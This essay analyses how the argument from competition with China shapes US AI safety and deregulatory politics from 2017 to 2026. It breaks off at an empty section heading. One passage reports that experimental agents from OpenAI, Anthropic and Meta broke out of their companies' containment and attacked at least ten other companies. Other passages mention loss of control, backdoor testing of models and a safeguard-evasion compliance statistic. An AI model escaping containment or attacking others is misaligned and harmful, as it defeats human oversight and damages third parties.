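# Whether the China-Competition Argument Unites or Divides AI Safety and Deregulatory Advocates

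## The two camps and the argument from competition with China

Since about 2017, American politicians, companies and campaigners have debated artificial intelligence (AI) largely in relation to China. In the China-competition frame, AI policy is mainly a contest with China that the United States must win. People who accept this frame disagree about which policies it supports. Some conclude that the government should test the most capable models and guard them against theft, because a hostile state could use them against the United States. Others conclude that the government should remove rules, because they slow American companies but not their Chinese rivals.

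Both conclusions appear in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the Trump administration's main statement of AI policy. The plan says that to keep America's lead, companies must be "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape", and it tells federal agencies to look for regulations to revise or repeal. It also calls for the government to evaluate frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, for their possible use in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It reasons that because America leads, the dangers in its models are a preview of what foreign adversaries will soon possess. The two requests are compatible because the evaluations are done in partnership with developers and bind no company, but they conflict once someone proposes making the tests compulsory.

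### The safety camp

The safety camp consists of groups that want voluntary or binding measures against severe harm from advanced AI. Its policy organizations include Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group in Washington, and the Institute for Law & AI, which does legal research. Most ask for some mix of testing, disclosure and security requirements for frontier developers, and for enough technical staff in government to check the results.

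Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and now called Coefficient Giving, was an important early funder. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, it paid for work at RAND and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, two research institutions whose ideas appear to have influenced the Biden administration. It also supported a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. (The foundation is also the primary funder of Transformer, a news publication about AI.) Companies have since provided money as well. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the political groups around AI, lists $40 million from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to Public First Action, a nonprofit that wants binding rules for frontier developers and seeks allies in both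 parties.

This camp includes both advocates of testing and advocates of a pause, who do not always agree. ControlAI, PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. They mainly fear loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. A testing rule that lets development continue once a model has passed does little to address that fear.

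Anthropic's position is far from that of pause advocates. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports rules for frontier developers, but he also wants democracies to build powerful AI before China does. In a 2024 essay, he described an "entente strategy." As Transformer summarizes it, allied countries would scale up quickly while keeping key chips from their rivals. Authoritarian states could then either become liberal democracies and share the economic benefits, or face a militarily superior alliance. Pause advocates would see this as a plan to race China, even with safety rules.

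### The deregulatory camp

The deregulatory camp consists of think tanks, investors, companies and officials who want few new rules on AI. Most of them also want preemption, a federal law or order that blocks or overrides state laws on the same subject. Preemption can come with a strict federal standard or a light one, but this camp usually wants a light one.

The camp's largest political group is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are committees that may spend without limit on elections. Gage lists $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and another $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman. In her summary, the network holds that regulation entrenches established companies and helps China. Andreessen had already gone further in an essay against safety regulation, calling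 Chinese global dominance in AI the greatest risk the technology poses. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, argues against state laws in particular. Its chief executive has argued that a patchwork of them would give China a chance to pull ahead.

The think tanks that want fewer rules do not all want less government. The R Street Institute favors free markets, while the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation represents a more interventionist strand. Kuntz (2024), in *Who's Afraid of the PRC?*, describes the foundation as industry-funded and pro-business, yet it has proposed that the United States copy parts of the Chinese model, with more government capital and direction behind new technology.

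The sharpest disagreement inside the camp is over export controls, government limits on selling certain goods abroad, here mainly advanced AI chips. China hawks, who see Beijing as a strategic threat that the United States must contain, consider the controls indispensable. The chipmaker Nvidia called them misguided and argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. David Sacks, a venture investor who became President Trump's adviser on AI, similarly argued that it is better for Chinese systems to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own.

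The hawks do not agree among themselves either. Hausenloy (2025), an independent policy researcher, separates those who want to accelerate America from those who want to obstruct China. Accelerators would clear away permits, regulations and copyright claims. Senator Ted Cruz expressed that side's attitude on his podcast when he said that, if there are going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American. Obstructors worry more about the technology itself, and they favor rigorous security evaluations and secrecy about how companies train their models. They are also wary of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, including Chinese developers. At the far end of this group, Hausenloy places people who would have America restrain its own work on superintelligence in exchange for a verifiable agreement with China, which puts them closer to ControlAI than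 to Andreessen.

Dividing the debate into two camps is a simplification, though a useful one for arguments about regulation. Gage counts six factions. Two of them are populist, one on the left and one among Trump's supporters, and both care more about jobs, data centers and the power of technology companies than about China.

### The argument from 2017 to 2025

American alarm began with a national AI plan that China's State Council released on July 20, 2017, and that DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) made available in English. The plan called for China to keep pace with advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies by 2025 and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. It described AI as a new focus of international competition, so the Americans who read it as a challenge did not invent the rivalry.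 But the plan also identified gaps in China's high-end chips and basic theory. It called for the first AI laws, ethical norms and means of assessing AI security to be in place by 2025, which gives little support to the view that China has no interest in rules.

Within a year, people were citing the rivalry in arguments about American law. On April 10, 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified before the Senate because the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained data on as many as 87 million users. Senator Orrin Hatch asked him which new laws would help and which would not. According to CNN's transcript, *Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg Testifies Before Congress* (2018), Zuckerberg agreed that companies should obtain special consent for sensitive features such as face recognition, but said they must still be able to innovate there, "or else we're going to fall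 behind Chinese competitors". His notes, which a news photographer captured, included a similar argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies, in case a senator proposed it.

Opponents of privacy and antitrust bills used the argument from competition with China for years before anyone proposed a safety law for frontier models. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, cites a 2021 paper in which an industry association presented House antitrust bills as threats to national security, and the US Chamber of Commerce's objections to a federal privacy bill in 2022. The institute's researchers reply that Beijing was also tightening antitrust enforcement and data protection during those years. Their reply weakens the claim that Chinese companies operate without rules, but it does not show that any particular American bill would have been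 cheap to comply with.

Meanwhile, national-security officials and advisers had cited the same rivalry as a reason for a larger government role. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in a 2018 defense bill. The commission's 15 members, chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, concluded in 2021 that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". The Washington Times (2021) reported that they wanted billions of dollars in public spending to keep the country from falling behind China. They also asked for tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment, and in October 2022 the Biden administration imposed broad controls on chips and the tools used to make them.

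The most ambitious request of that sort came in November 2024 from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations with China. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the commission defined as systems at least as good as people across all cognitive domains and better than the sharpest human minds at every task. All 12 members, from both parties, approved the report. It names two specific actions under this recommendation, neither of which concerns safety: long-term contracts for AI and data center companies, and the top priority rating in defense procurement for the goods the program would need. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that it was critical for the United States to be the "first mover" and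 that the commission had more or less left the method to the executive branch.

Two months later, on January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to the best American systems in mathematics and programming. Trump was inaugurated the same day and revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. Sacks said R1 proved him right, arguing that the order had held American companies back without regard for whether China would do the same to its own. Amodei responded to DeepSeek with an essay in favor of stronger export controls. Both men assumed that China was close behind, but they favored different policies because Sacks saw domestic rules as the obstacle and Amodei saw China's access to chips as the danger.

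The Action Plan followed in July 2025. Sacks signed it with Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Marco Rubio, then national security adviser. Much of it is what the deregulatory camp had asked for. The plan tells agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funding, and to limit that funding where the rules might make it less effective. This falls short of preemption, and the plan adds that Washington should not interfere with "prudent" state laws that do not unduly restrict innovation. It also encourages open-weight models, partly for their geopolitical value, and orders a review of earlier consumer-protection cases that might burden AI companies.

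Other passages of America's AI Action Plan could have come from a safety group. The plan concedes that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood" and proposes research on control and interpretability (the study of why a model produces a given output). It also calls for tighter export controls and for testing Chinese models for hidden backdoors. Institutions that receive federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and the government would enforce this requirement rather than take the institutions' word. The administration was therefore willing in 2025 to impose a binding safety rule on laboratories that order DNA, while it left the arrangement with frontier developers voluntary.

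### Shared threat model and tactical alignment

Each camp praised parts of America's AI Action Plan. R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* presents the plan as a roadmap for private-sector-led innovation that will win the race against China. Americans for Responsible Innovation praised the testing for biological and chemical threats, and the Institute for Law & AI argued that government capacity to guard against such weapons should be a bipartisan priority. Christopher Covino, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), welcomed the plan's recognition that American innovation depends on security.

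Praise from both sides is weak evidence of agreement, since they mostly praised different pages. Two groups that support the same page may have a shared threat model, meaning they agree on what the danger is and how it would come about, or they may be in tactical alignment, meaning they support the same measure for different reasons. A tactical alliance may end when those reasons lead the groups to support different measures.

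*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes three sets of beliefs that help to distinguish the two camps. Andrea Miotti, one of its four authors, leads ControlAI, which is a party to the dispute, but the distinctions do not depend on his side being right. People who hold the dominance doctrine expect the first country to build superintelligence to gain overwhelming military and economic power over all others. Those who hold the extinction doctrine expect humanity to lose control of such a system, whoever builds it. Those who hold the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much human work but leave the present order of states and markets standing. People in the first two groups largely agree about how quickly AI will advance and how powerful it will become. They disagree about whether its builders will be able to control it, and therefore about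 whether winning the race would make a country safe.

Suppose that a senator from the first camp and a campaigner from the second both support federal testing of frontier models, and that the tests reveal a system of great military value. The senator will want the armed forces to have it quickly, and the campaigner will want work on it to stop. Their alliance was tactical, and the result of the tests they both supported would end it. If they had both feared the same thing, such as a terrorist group using a model to design a pathogen, a worrying result would have led them to want the same response.

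Advocates take three positions on framing AI policy as competition with China. Some argue that appeals to national security bring conservatives to AI safety, because national security is a reason they already accept for testing and securing models. Others argue that competition with China requires light regulation, because rules delay American developers and let China take the lead. A third group argues that the frame fuels race dynamics, in which rivals cut back on safety because each fears the other will win, and that safety groups should therefore oppose the frame.

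## The case that national-security arguments win conservative support for AI safety

The argument that appeals to national security can bring conservatives to AI safety has four steps:

1. Conservatives already accept that the state may restrict private business to protect national security.
2. The severe risks of advanced AI are security risks. A foreign government could steal a model, an attacker could use one to shut down a power grid or design a pathogen, and a system could escape human control.
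3. Conservatives will therefore accept testing and security rules that they would reject under the name of "AI safety".
4. Security institutions survive elections, so rules that depend on them will last.

Humans First, a group that campaigns among Trump's supporters, noted in a May 2026 letter to the president that the government already controls nuclear materials and certifies aircraft. It argued that the government should treat the most powerful AI systems with "the same seriousness and care" (quoted in the Washington Examiner, *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models*, 2026). Few conservatives object to either kind of control, so the group is asking them to extend a power they already accept.

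The second step is harder for loss of control, which sounds less like a military threat than theft or sabotage does. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that has long campaigned on the dangers of AI, presented it to a Republican White House as a threat to the president's own authority. In its advice on the AI Action Plan, the institute asked for mandatory off-switches and a halt to the development of uncontrollable AI, and described these measures as "protecting the presidency from loss of control".

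Other safety groups have gone further and adopted the goals of the China hawks. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a research nonprofit in San Francisco, told the administration that AI policy should rest on nonproliferation, deterrence and competitiveness. It took these from *Superintelligence Strategy*, which the nonprofit's founder, Dan Hendrycks, wrote with Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. The fund's *Action Fund Policy Priorities* begin with federal money for American chip factories, in case China invades Taiwan. Model safeguards, whistleblower protections and a duty on developers to know their customers come lower on the list, and the fund justifies all three by the threat of cyberattacks and other malicious use.

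In July 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) sent the administration a letter after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The group's president, Brad Carson, and the other signers asked for clear rules on testing, incident reports and evaluation before release. They wrote that such protections would also preserve America's lead in AI.

There is little evidence for the fourth step. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, but his Commerce Department kept the AI Safety Institute, the office that tests frontier models. In June 2025, the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and directed it toward national-security risks. It kept much of its work under the new name, as we would expect if the argument were right. But this is one office and one change of president, and the office had no power to compel developers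 under either name.

### A secure lead as time for caution

A related argument is that America needs a lead over China to be careful. A developer with a two-year lead can pause for three months to fix a dangerous fault and still be ahead, while one that is level with its rival would fall behind. Amodei's entente strategy depends partly on this idea.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the argument at length in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He extrapolated trends in computing power and algorithmic efficiency and concluded that AGI was plausible by 2027. Automated researchers might then make a decade's worth of algorithmic progress in a year or less. During that year, a lead of a few months could become militarily decisive, and developers would also have to keep control of systems that were rapidly becoming smarter than humans. He thought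 a two-year lead would leave time to slow down and solve such problems, but a two-month lead would not.

Security therefore mattered to him as much as speed. He thought American laboratories were so poorly protected that China could erase their lead by stealing their models and research secrets. He wanted the laboratories tightly secured, and he expected the government to take over the effort before the end of the decade. He doubted that a treaty could hold while the race was close, but he suggested offering China a deal once America was clearly going to win.

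Anthropic's policy paper *2028*, published on May 14, 2026, is the most recent statement of the argument by a developer. It estimates that American models are at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones and says policy could extend that lead to 12 to 24 months by 2028. *2028* argues that a longer lead would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules and norms. In a close race, companies would feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments might hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic also expects safety talks with Chinese experts to go best when America has a large advantage.

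Part of the case depends on Chinese developers being less careful than American ones. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and that none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. It also cites a government test in which a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of evading safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures support the claim that it matters who leads, but they don't show how cautious a leader would be.

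In the paper, Anthropic asks the government to close loopholes in export controls, stop Chinese laboratories from copying American models by harvesting their outputs (distillation), and promote exports of American AI. None of these is a testing rule, although elsewhere Anthropic supports rules for frontier developers. Limits on distillation would also protect Anthropic's own business. The four-step argument treats the threat from China as a reason to test American models now, whereas Anthropic wants to secure the American lead first and expects this to make good rules easier to adopt.

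A lead over China would allow American companies to be cautious without requiring it. In Anthropic's favorable scenario the lead is still growing in 2028, whereas a country that used its lead to be cautious would see it shrink. American companies also compete with one another, and a two-year lead over China gives OpenAI no extra time against Google. The companies would have to agree to use the lead for caution, or the government would have to make them. Aschenbrenner proposed a single government project, which would end the rivalry among American developers, but Anthropic's paper contains no equivalent proposal.

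### What conservatives have asked for

The strongest evidence that conservatives will accept binding rules is the letter that Humans First organized. On May 15, 2026, Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and about 60 other Trump supporters asked the president for an executive order under which the government would test and approve potentially dangerous frontier models before their release. This was much stricter than the Action Plan, which had left testing voluntary.

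Around three dozen of the signers were church leaders, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*. Amy Kremer, the chair of Humans First and a founder of Women for Trump, also signed. The Decoder also lists Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies and Ryan Girdusky of the 1776 Project PAC, both from established conservative organizations. It names Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute as well. Steinhauser and Van Beek already worked for groups concerned with AI risk, so their signatures don't show that the argument converted anyone.

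Most of the signers' reasons concerned security. They mentioned bioweapons, attacks on critical infrastructure and the manipulation of financial markets, and Gizmodo's *Steve Bannon Petitions Trump to Review New AI Models Before Their Release* also quotes them on election integrity and military capabilities. They also wrote of threats to children, workers and Americans' "way of life", and accused "unelected elites" of experimenting on the public. Press reports of the letter do not list competition with China among its reasons. The closest is a statement that America should lead the world in AI innovation. The letter is therefore good evidence for the security argument but not for the China-competition frame. It also does not show which reason moved the signers. Daniel Schiff, a policy scientist at Purdue University, told WCBM's reporter that it remained to be seen which of the concerns would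 resonate most with conservatives.

The White House had already moved partway toward government oversight of AI models. The Washington Examiner reported that companies including Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to give the government early access to their models for national-security reviews. But Axios' *Scoop* (2026) found that even officials who favored testing had backed away from the idea of government approval for models.

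Six days after the letter, Trump declined to sign a much milder order. Companies could have chosen to submit their most advanced models to national-security agencies up to 90 days before release, and Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated their support. Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg had lobbied against the order at the last minute. Trump explained that "we're leading China" and that he did not want to get in the way of that. This is a serious problem for the argument, because he cited competition with China to reject even a voluntary order that put security agencies in charge and had the support of two leading developers. He later signed a reduced version, which Kremer claimed as a victory, according to Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming*.

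Within weeks, however, the administration was restricting American models more severely than the rejected order would have done. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide access into tiers after officials assessed its capabilities. A government that disliked regulation had used state power against American companies once it saw a security danger, which largely fits the first two steps of the argument. But it acted case by case, with few rules and little transparency, and security fears had not produced the standards safety groups want, which developers can know in advance.

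Humans First's later campaigns show that its reasons are mixed. In April, Kremer (2026) wrote mainly about the political money of "Big AI billionaires". Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026) reports that the group planned rallies across the country on July 18 against the expansion of data centers. People whose main aim was to outbuild China would be unlikely to support those rallies.

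Its "America First AI Policy", published in October, is closer to the hawks' position. Gold (2026) reported on the platform in *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*. Export controls are the usual tool for holding back Chinese AI. Visa restrictions could serve the same purpose by keeping out spies, but they also appeal to people who want to protect American jobs from foreign workers. The platform suggests that the group added rivalry with China to a program it had first built on other grounds.

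The group's influence is uncertain. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) quotes a source familiar with the administration who said that nobody in Humans First had any access to or influence in the White House. Officials who disagree with a pressure group have reason to deny its influence, but Trump's decision in May is consistent with the remark.

The nonprofit Public First Action uses the China argument more directly. In July 2026, it announced a $15 million project to support Republicans in the midterm elections, including more than $7 million for advertising. The first advertisements featured Senators Josh Hawley, Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody and Representative Byron Donalds. According to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026), the group then planned to advertise for a dozen Republicans who had backed tighter controls on semiconductors and sensitive technology, and to support members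 who had worked to keep preemption out of the annual defense bill.

The project therefore rewards one position that hawks take because of China and another that has more to do with states' rights. Its co-founder Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, argued from distrust of the industry, saying that AI companies had spent millions telling Washington that "any guardrail is an attack on innovation". A Republican could earn the group's support by voting for chip controls without accepting a testing rule for an American developer. By mid-October, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) described the safety PACs as a major funding force in the midterms.

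China is the main AI concern of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that former Trump officials founded in 2021. Its *America First AI Agenda* (2025) warns that China could "control the 21st century" if it leads in AI. The agenda rejects both "onerous regulations" and acceleration without guardrails. It also argues for restraint on conservative grounds, saying that America must not become like China by using AI for censorship and mass surveillance. Other parts cover job losses, bias against conservatives, and chatbots that show sexual content to children.

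The America First Policy Institute makes its firmest demands on AI companies out of concern for children. It would prohibit certain chatbot conversations and require companies to report dangerous ones to parents and the government. To protect models from Chinese theft, it proposes voluntary guidance and a preference in government purchasing for developers who follow the guidance. It does want binding rules on DNA orders by laboratories with federal research money, as the Action Plan does, and would "require or incentivize" developers to publish security incidents and evaluations. A month later, the institute's *An America First Federal AI Framework* said that some state laws "cede ground to China" but defended state rules on child safety and transparency.

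Among these groups, those that emphasize China more do not make stricter demands on frontier developers. Humans First asked for the most in May and, so far as the press reports show, said little about Beijing. The America First Policy Institute says the most about Beijing and asks for much less. Three groups are too few to establish a rule, and they are not fully independent, since Stewart was also the first chair of the institute's AI team, according to the institute's *AFPI Launches Artificial Intelligence Team* (2025).

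Much conservative support for AI rules has nothing to do with national security. In March 2026, the Heritage Foundation, the Family Policy Alliance and other conservative groups formed a coalition for tougher rules and planned to spend at least eight figures that year. Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026) describes a campaign about parents, creators and workers, with a video that attacked the richest companies in history for resisting safeguards. Woolf interviewed Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, for *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. Paxton objected to a federal ban on state AI rules because it would have undone a law that protected children. Bannon's alliances are also broad. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that he would join Senator Bernie Sanders at an event for "pro-human" AI. If conservatives would have supported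 rules for these reasons anyway, campaigners for the security argument cannot take credit for their support.

### The charge that donors built the movement

Some conservatives consider the effort a deception. In The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel called Humans First a "censorship vehicle" that effective altruists had disguised as a popular movement. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and many of its members and donors worry about AI. Schachtel wrote that Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal, who worked at the Center for AI Safety, had incorporated Humans First without advertising the connection. The center had received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving.

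Sacks shared the essay and repeated its description of the group's program as "a censorship power play". Musk called the essay "troubling". Both men had a stake in the dispute, because Sacks was setting the administration's AI policy and Musk ran an AI company.

Joe Allen, a contributor to Bannon's program whom Schachtel described as a recruit, replied that he had not been "head-hunted and stooged" and had worked on the subject for years. The Center for AI Safety answered that the less influence effective altruism had on AI safety, the better. But Jeremy Ornstein, an organizer at Humans First, confirmed an important part of the charge when he said that the center had incubated the group and lent it money that it would repay once it had raised donations. NBC News Clone's *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*, a copy of an NBC News report, includes these replies. Transformer's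 *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* adds that Allen met Zhang and Hendrycks in 2025 and, by his own account, began discussing the new group with them that summer.

The organization first called itself nonpartisan and had a liberal wing under Alexander McCoy, who had helped organize events for Kamala Harris's presidential campaign. By May it was describing itself as a conservative movement. The Daily Wire argued that this branding was false, citing the staff's progressive histories and the group's use of Action Network, a platform for progressive organizers.

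The documents and admissions show that a safety organization with money from Coefficient Giving started Humans First, but not that donors direct its positions or that Bannon and the pastors signed a letter they did not believe. Schachtel himself allowed that Bannon's skepticism about AI might be genuine, and said that the organizers had "harvested" such views. That fairly describes tactical alignment, which is not fraudulent. The letter also does not support the charge of censorship, since the signers wanted tests for dangerous capabilities such as help with bioweapons. The group's platform even appears to conflict with the wishes of its incubator, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The fund wants immigration reform to keep highly skilled workers in the country, while Humans First wants visa restrictions, although the two could be compatible if the restrictions are narrow.

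Public First Action has a different problem with disclosure, because it does not have to name its donors. It said in June that it had raised $80 million. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that Anthropic had given only an initial $20 million, although Gage's guide lists $40 million from the company. On either figure, at least half the money came from others. Citation Needed, which tracks political spending, lists no public backer of the nonprofit except Anthropic. The known money thus comes from a frontier developer with its own interest in how Washington regulates AI, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the rest comes from effective altruists.

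If security arguments have really persuaded conservatives, some of them should keep asking for testing after the money from safety donors runs out. Whether they do matters more to this argument than where the money came from, because a safety nonprofit can pay for a website and collect signatures but cannot make a senator vote against his party's president.

### What the argument predicts

If advocates of the security argument are right, Republicans who vote against a "safety" bill would vote for the same testing requirement if a national-security agency enforced it. Republican voters would support testing more when they hear about stolen models and bioweapons than when they hear about AI safety, and a mention of China would not weaken that support. Conservative officials would accept some delay to an American model even when a Chinese rival is close behind, and they would favor fixed rules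 over the improvised restrictions of summer 2026.

The alliance should survive disputes over chips and company profits, because its members would still share a fear of attack. Testing offices should keep their staff and powers under the next president, even one from the other party. If Amodei and Aschenbrenner are right about the value of a lead, American developers should spend more time testing their models as their lead over China grows.

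## The case that competing with China requires light regulation

Advocates of light regulation argue that the country that leads in AI will have the most economic and military power, and that America's lead is small. They say that rules slow American developers, and that China will not bind its own developers to the same degree. They conclude that new American rules help China, which was Trump's reason for refusing to sign the testing order in May 2026. In their view, rules that differ from state to state help China most.

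Few advocates state every step of the argument. The most complete version is *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, a paper from American Global Strategies, a consulting firm that draws on former national-security officials. Andreessen, Cruz, Sacks and OpenAI have each defended some of the steps. Some steps are much better supported than others.

### What the winner would gain

After a Senate hearing in May 2025, Cruz said that the winner of the AI race "will dominate the coming decades, both economically and militarily", according to Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*. American Global Strategies says AI might have so large an effect because it can go into factories, logistics, intelligence analysis and weapons all at once, whereas nuclear weapons and precision-guided munitions gave a few states a temporary advantage in war. A country that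 fell behind would depend on foreign technology and be vulnerable to coercion.

Cruz and Andreessen also argue from values. In remarks at a September 2025 hearing, published by the Senate Commerce Committee as *Sen. Cruz*, the senator warned that a Chinese victory risks "an order built on surveillance and coercion". Andreessen made much the same argument in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, where he expected China to export its methods of controlling a population through 5G networks, infrastructure loans and apps such as TikTok. He took his strategy, "We win, they lose", from Ronald Reagan's approach to the Soviet Union.

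How much this premise supports light regulation depends on the kind of race. If the first country to reach a certain capability gains a permanent advantage, a three-month delay could decide the outcome. American Global Strategies instead calls the race "a marathon, not a sprint". In a long race, one three-month delay matters little, but a rule that slows every release for a decade could matter a lot. Advocates who think the race is long therefore have a better case against permanent burdens than against one round of tests.

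### How small the lead is

In March 2025, Christopher Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, sent the White House the company's proposals for the AI Action Plan. He wrote that DeepSeek's R1 showed America's lead "is not wide and is narrowing".

Sacks had stronger evidence in July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see), at roughly 40% lower cost. Sacks wrote that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on data centers and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release, and that "this is how you lose the AI race."

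Kimi K3 is good evidence that the lead was small, at least in some kinds of work, but poor evidence that regulation had made it small. The approval process that Sacks attacked was still a proposal, and the export controls that had interrupted Anthropic's business in June were weeks old, too recent to explain how Moonshot had caught up. Sacks was predicting what approval rules would do, and his prediction depends on the next premise.

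### Rules as a brake on American companies

Cruz's main evidence is the history of the internet. In his opening statement at the May 2025 hearing, transcribed in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Video Sen. Ted Cruz presiding over hearing with Sam Altman* (2025), he praised the Telecommunications Act of 1996 and a ten-year moratorium on internet taxes that Congress passed in 1998. He contrasted this approach with Europe's heavier regulation. He said that the American and European economies were about the same size in the early 1990s, that the American economy is now more than 50% larger, and that European companies attract only 6% of the world's funding for AI startups.

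The comparison with Europe does not isolate the effect of regulation. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*, Cruz himself attributes the growth gap to technology and the shale boom, and internet law does not explain the shale boom. American Global Strategies lists other American advantages, including deep capital markets and research universities. Europe's experience is a reason to worry about heavy regulation in general, but it is weak evidence about the effects of requiring tests for a handful of frontier models.

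Cruz objects even to rules that cost companies little. At the hearing he said that America could not allow regulation, "even the supposedly benign kind", to choke innovation, and he included government guidance documents among his examples. Andreessen's essay gives a reason to oppose such rules. He had watched governments and activists press social media companies to remove content, and he concluded that any framework for restricting the worst material leads to demands for more restrictions. If he is right, the cost of the first rule matters little because later rules will do the damage. Tests of whether AI models help people make bioweapons might expand in the same way, but his example concerns limits on speech, so he would need to show it.

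Light regulation leaves existing law in place. Andreessen argued that hacking, theft and making a bioweapon are already crimes, and that governments should use AI to defend against them. Cruz's SANDBOX Act would let a company request a two-year waiver from a federal regulation that obstructs its use of AI, if the company accepts responsibility in writing for reducing risks to health and consumers. Laffin (2026), in *America couldn’t govern AI if it wanted to*, is less confident that the dangers are manageable. He thinks regulation needs a shared morality that Americans have lost, so all they can do is beat China and pray that the catastrophes are small.

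On September 15, 2026, the America First Policy Institute took a position close to Cruz's. In a statement headed "America Must Win the AI Race and Protect National Security", Michael Faulkender, who chairs its AI work, called on the government to address legitimate security risks "through existing authorities", meaning powers it already has. The institute had drawn attention to such risks four days earlier, when it published a report on experimental agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that broke out of their companies' containment between April and August and attacked at least ten other companies.

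Regulation under existing law is not always light, however. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations described the June controls on Anthropic's two most capable models as the first time the government had treated a frontier model itself as a controlled item. Officials imposed the controls without a new law. A company that fears sudden intervention might prefer a new statute with fixed tests to an old one that gives officials broad discretion.

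### Rules that bind only one side

After the release of Kimi K3, Sacks wrote that other countries "won't play by our rules" if America slows itself down. OpenAI had told the White House that China could benefit from "regulatory arbitrage", because states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones.

Open-weight models strengthen this point. If a state required developers to test models before release, OpenAI would have to comply or face penalties, but Moonshot could publish its weights from Beijing and a company in that state could download them the same day. The state could instead regulate the company that runs the model, but then an American business would bear the burden.

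Advocates disagree about how strictly China regulates its own developers. American Global Strategies says Chinese industries are "paradoxically very lightly regulated" for a country with so much state control. A Fortune commentary (2026) arguing that U.S. state laws harm startups concedes that Beijing's approach is "hardly a model of light-touch regulation". The commentary attributes China's advantage to its single national framework for companies.

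These claims support different policies. If Chinese developers face almost no rules, any serious American rule might give them an advantage. But if their rules are strict and uniform, Congress could pass a similarly strict national law without putting American companies at a disadvantage. The second claim is therefore a good argument for preemption but a weak one for light regulation. It also fits better with the Chinese government's 2017 plan, which called for AI laws and security assessments by 2025.

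The camp has nevertheless concentrated its effort on state law. OpenAI counted 781 AI bills in the states in early 2025. R Street Institute's *Blue State AI Regulations Could Threaten U.S. Competitiveness* put the number of pending state and local laws above 1,000 later that year, after the Senate had dropped a ten-year moratorium on state rules. *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'* (Bove, 2026) quotes Sacks telling a Davos audience that America could lose if it had "1,200 different AI laws in the states". OpenAI and R Street counted proposals, many of which will never pass, so their figures exaggerate the patchwork of laws companies face.

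One strict law in California could still matter more than hundreds of failed bills. OpenAI proposed a voluntary federal partnership whose members would be exempt from state rules on the security of frontier models, citing as an example of such rules SB 1047, a California safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. American Global Strategies wants a five-to-ten-year pause on conflicting state rules, under a federal framework.

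### The American Edge campaign

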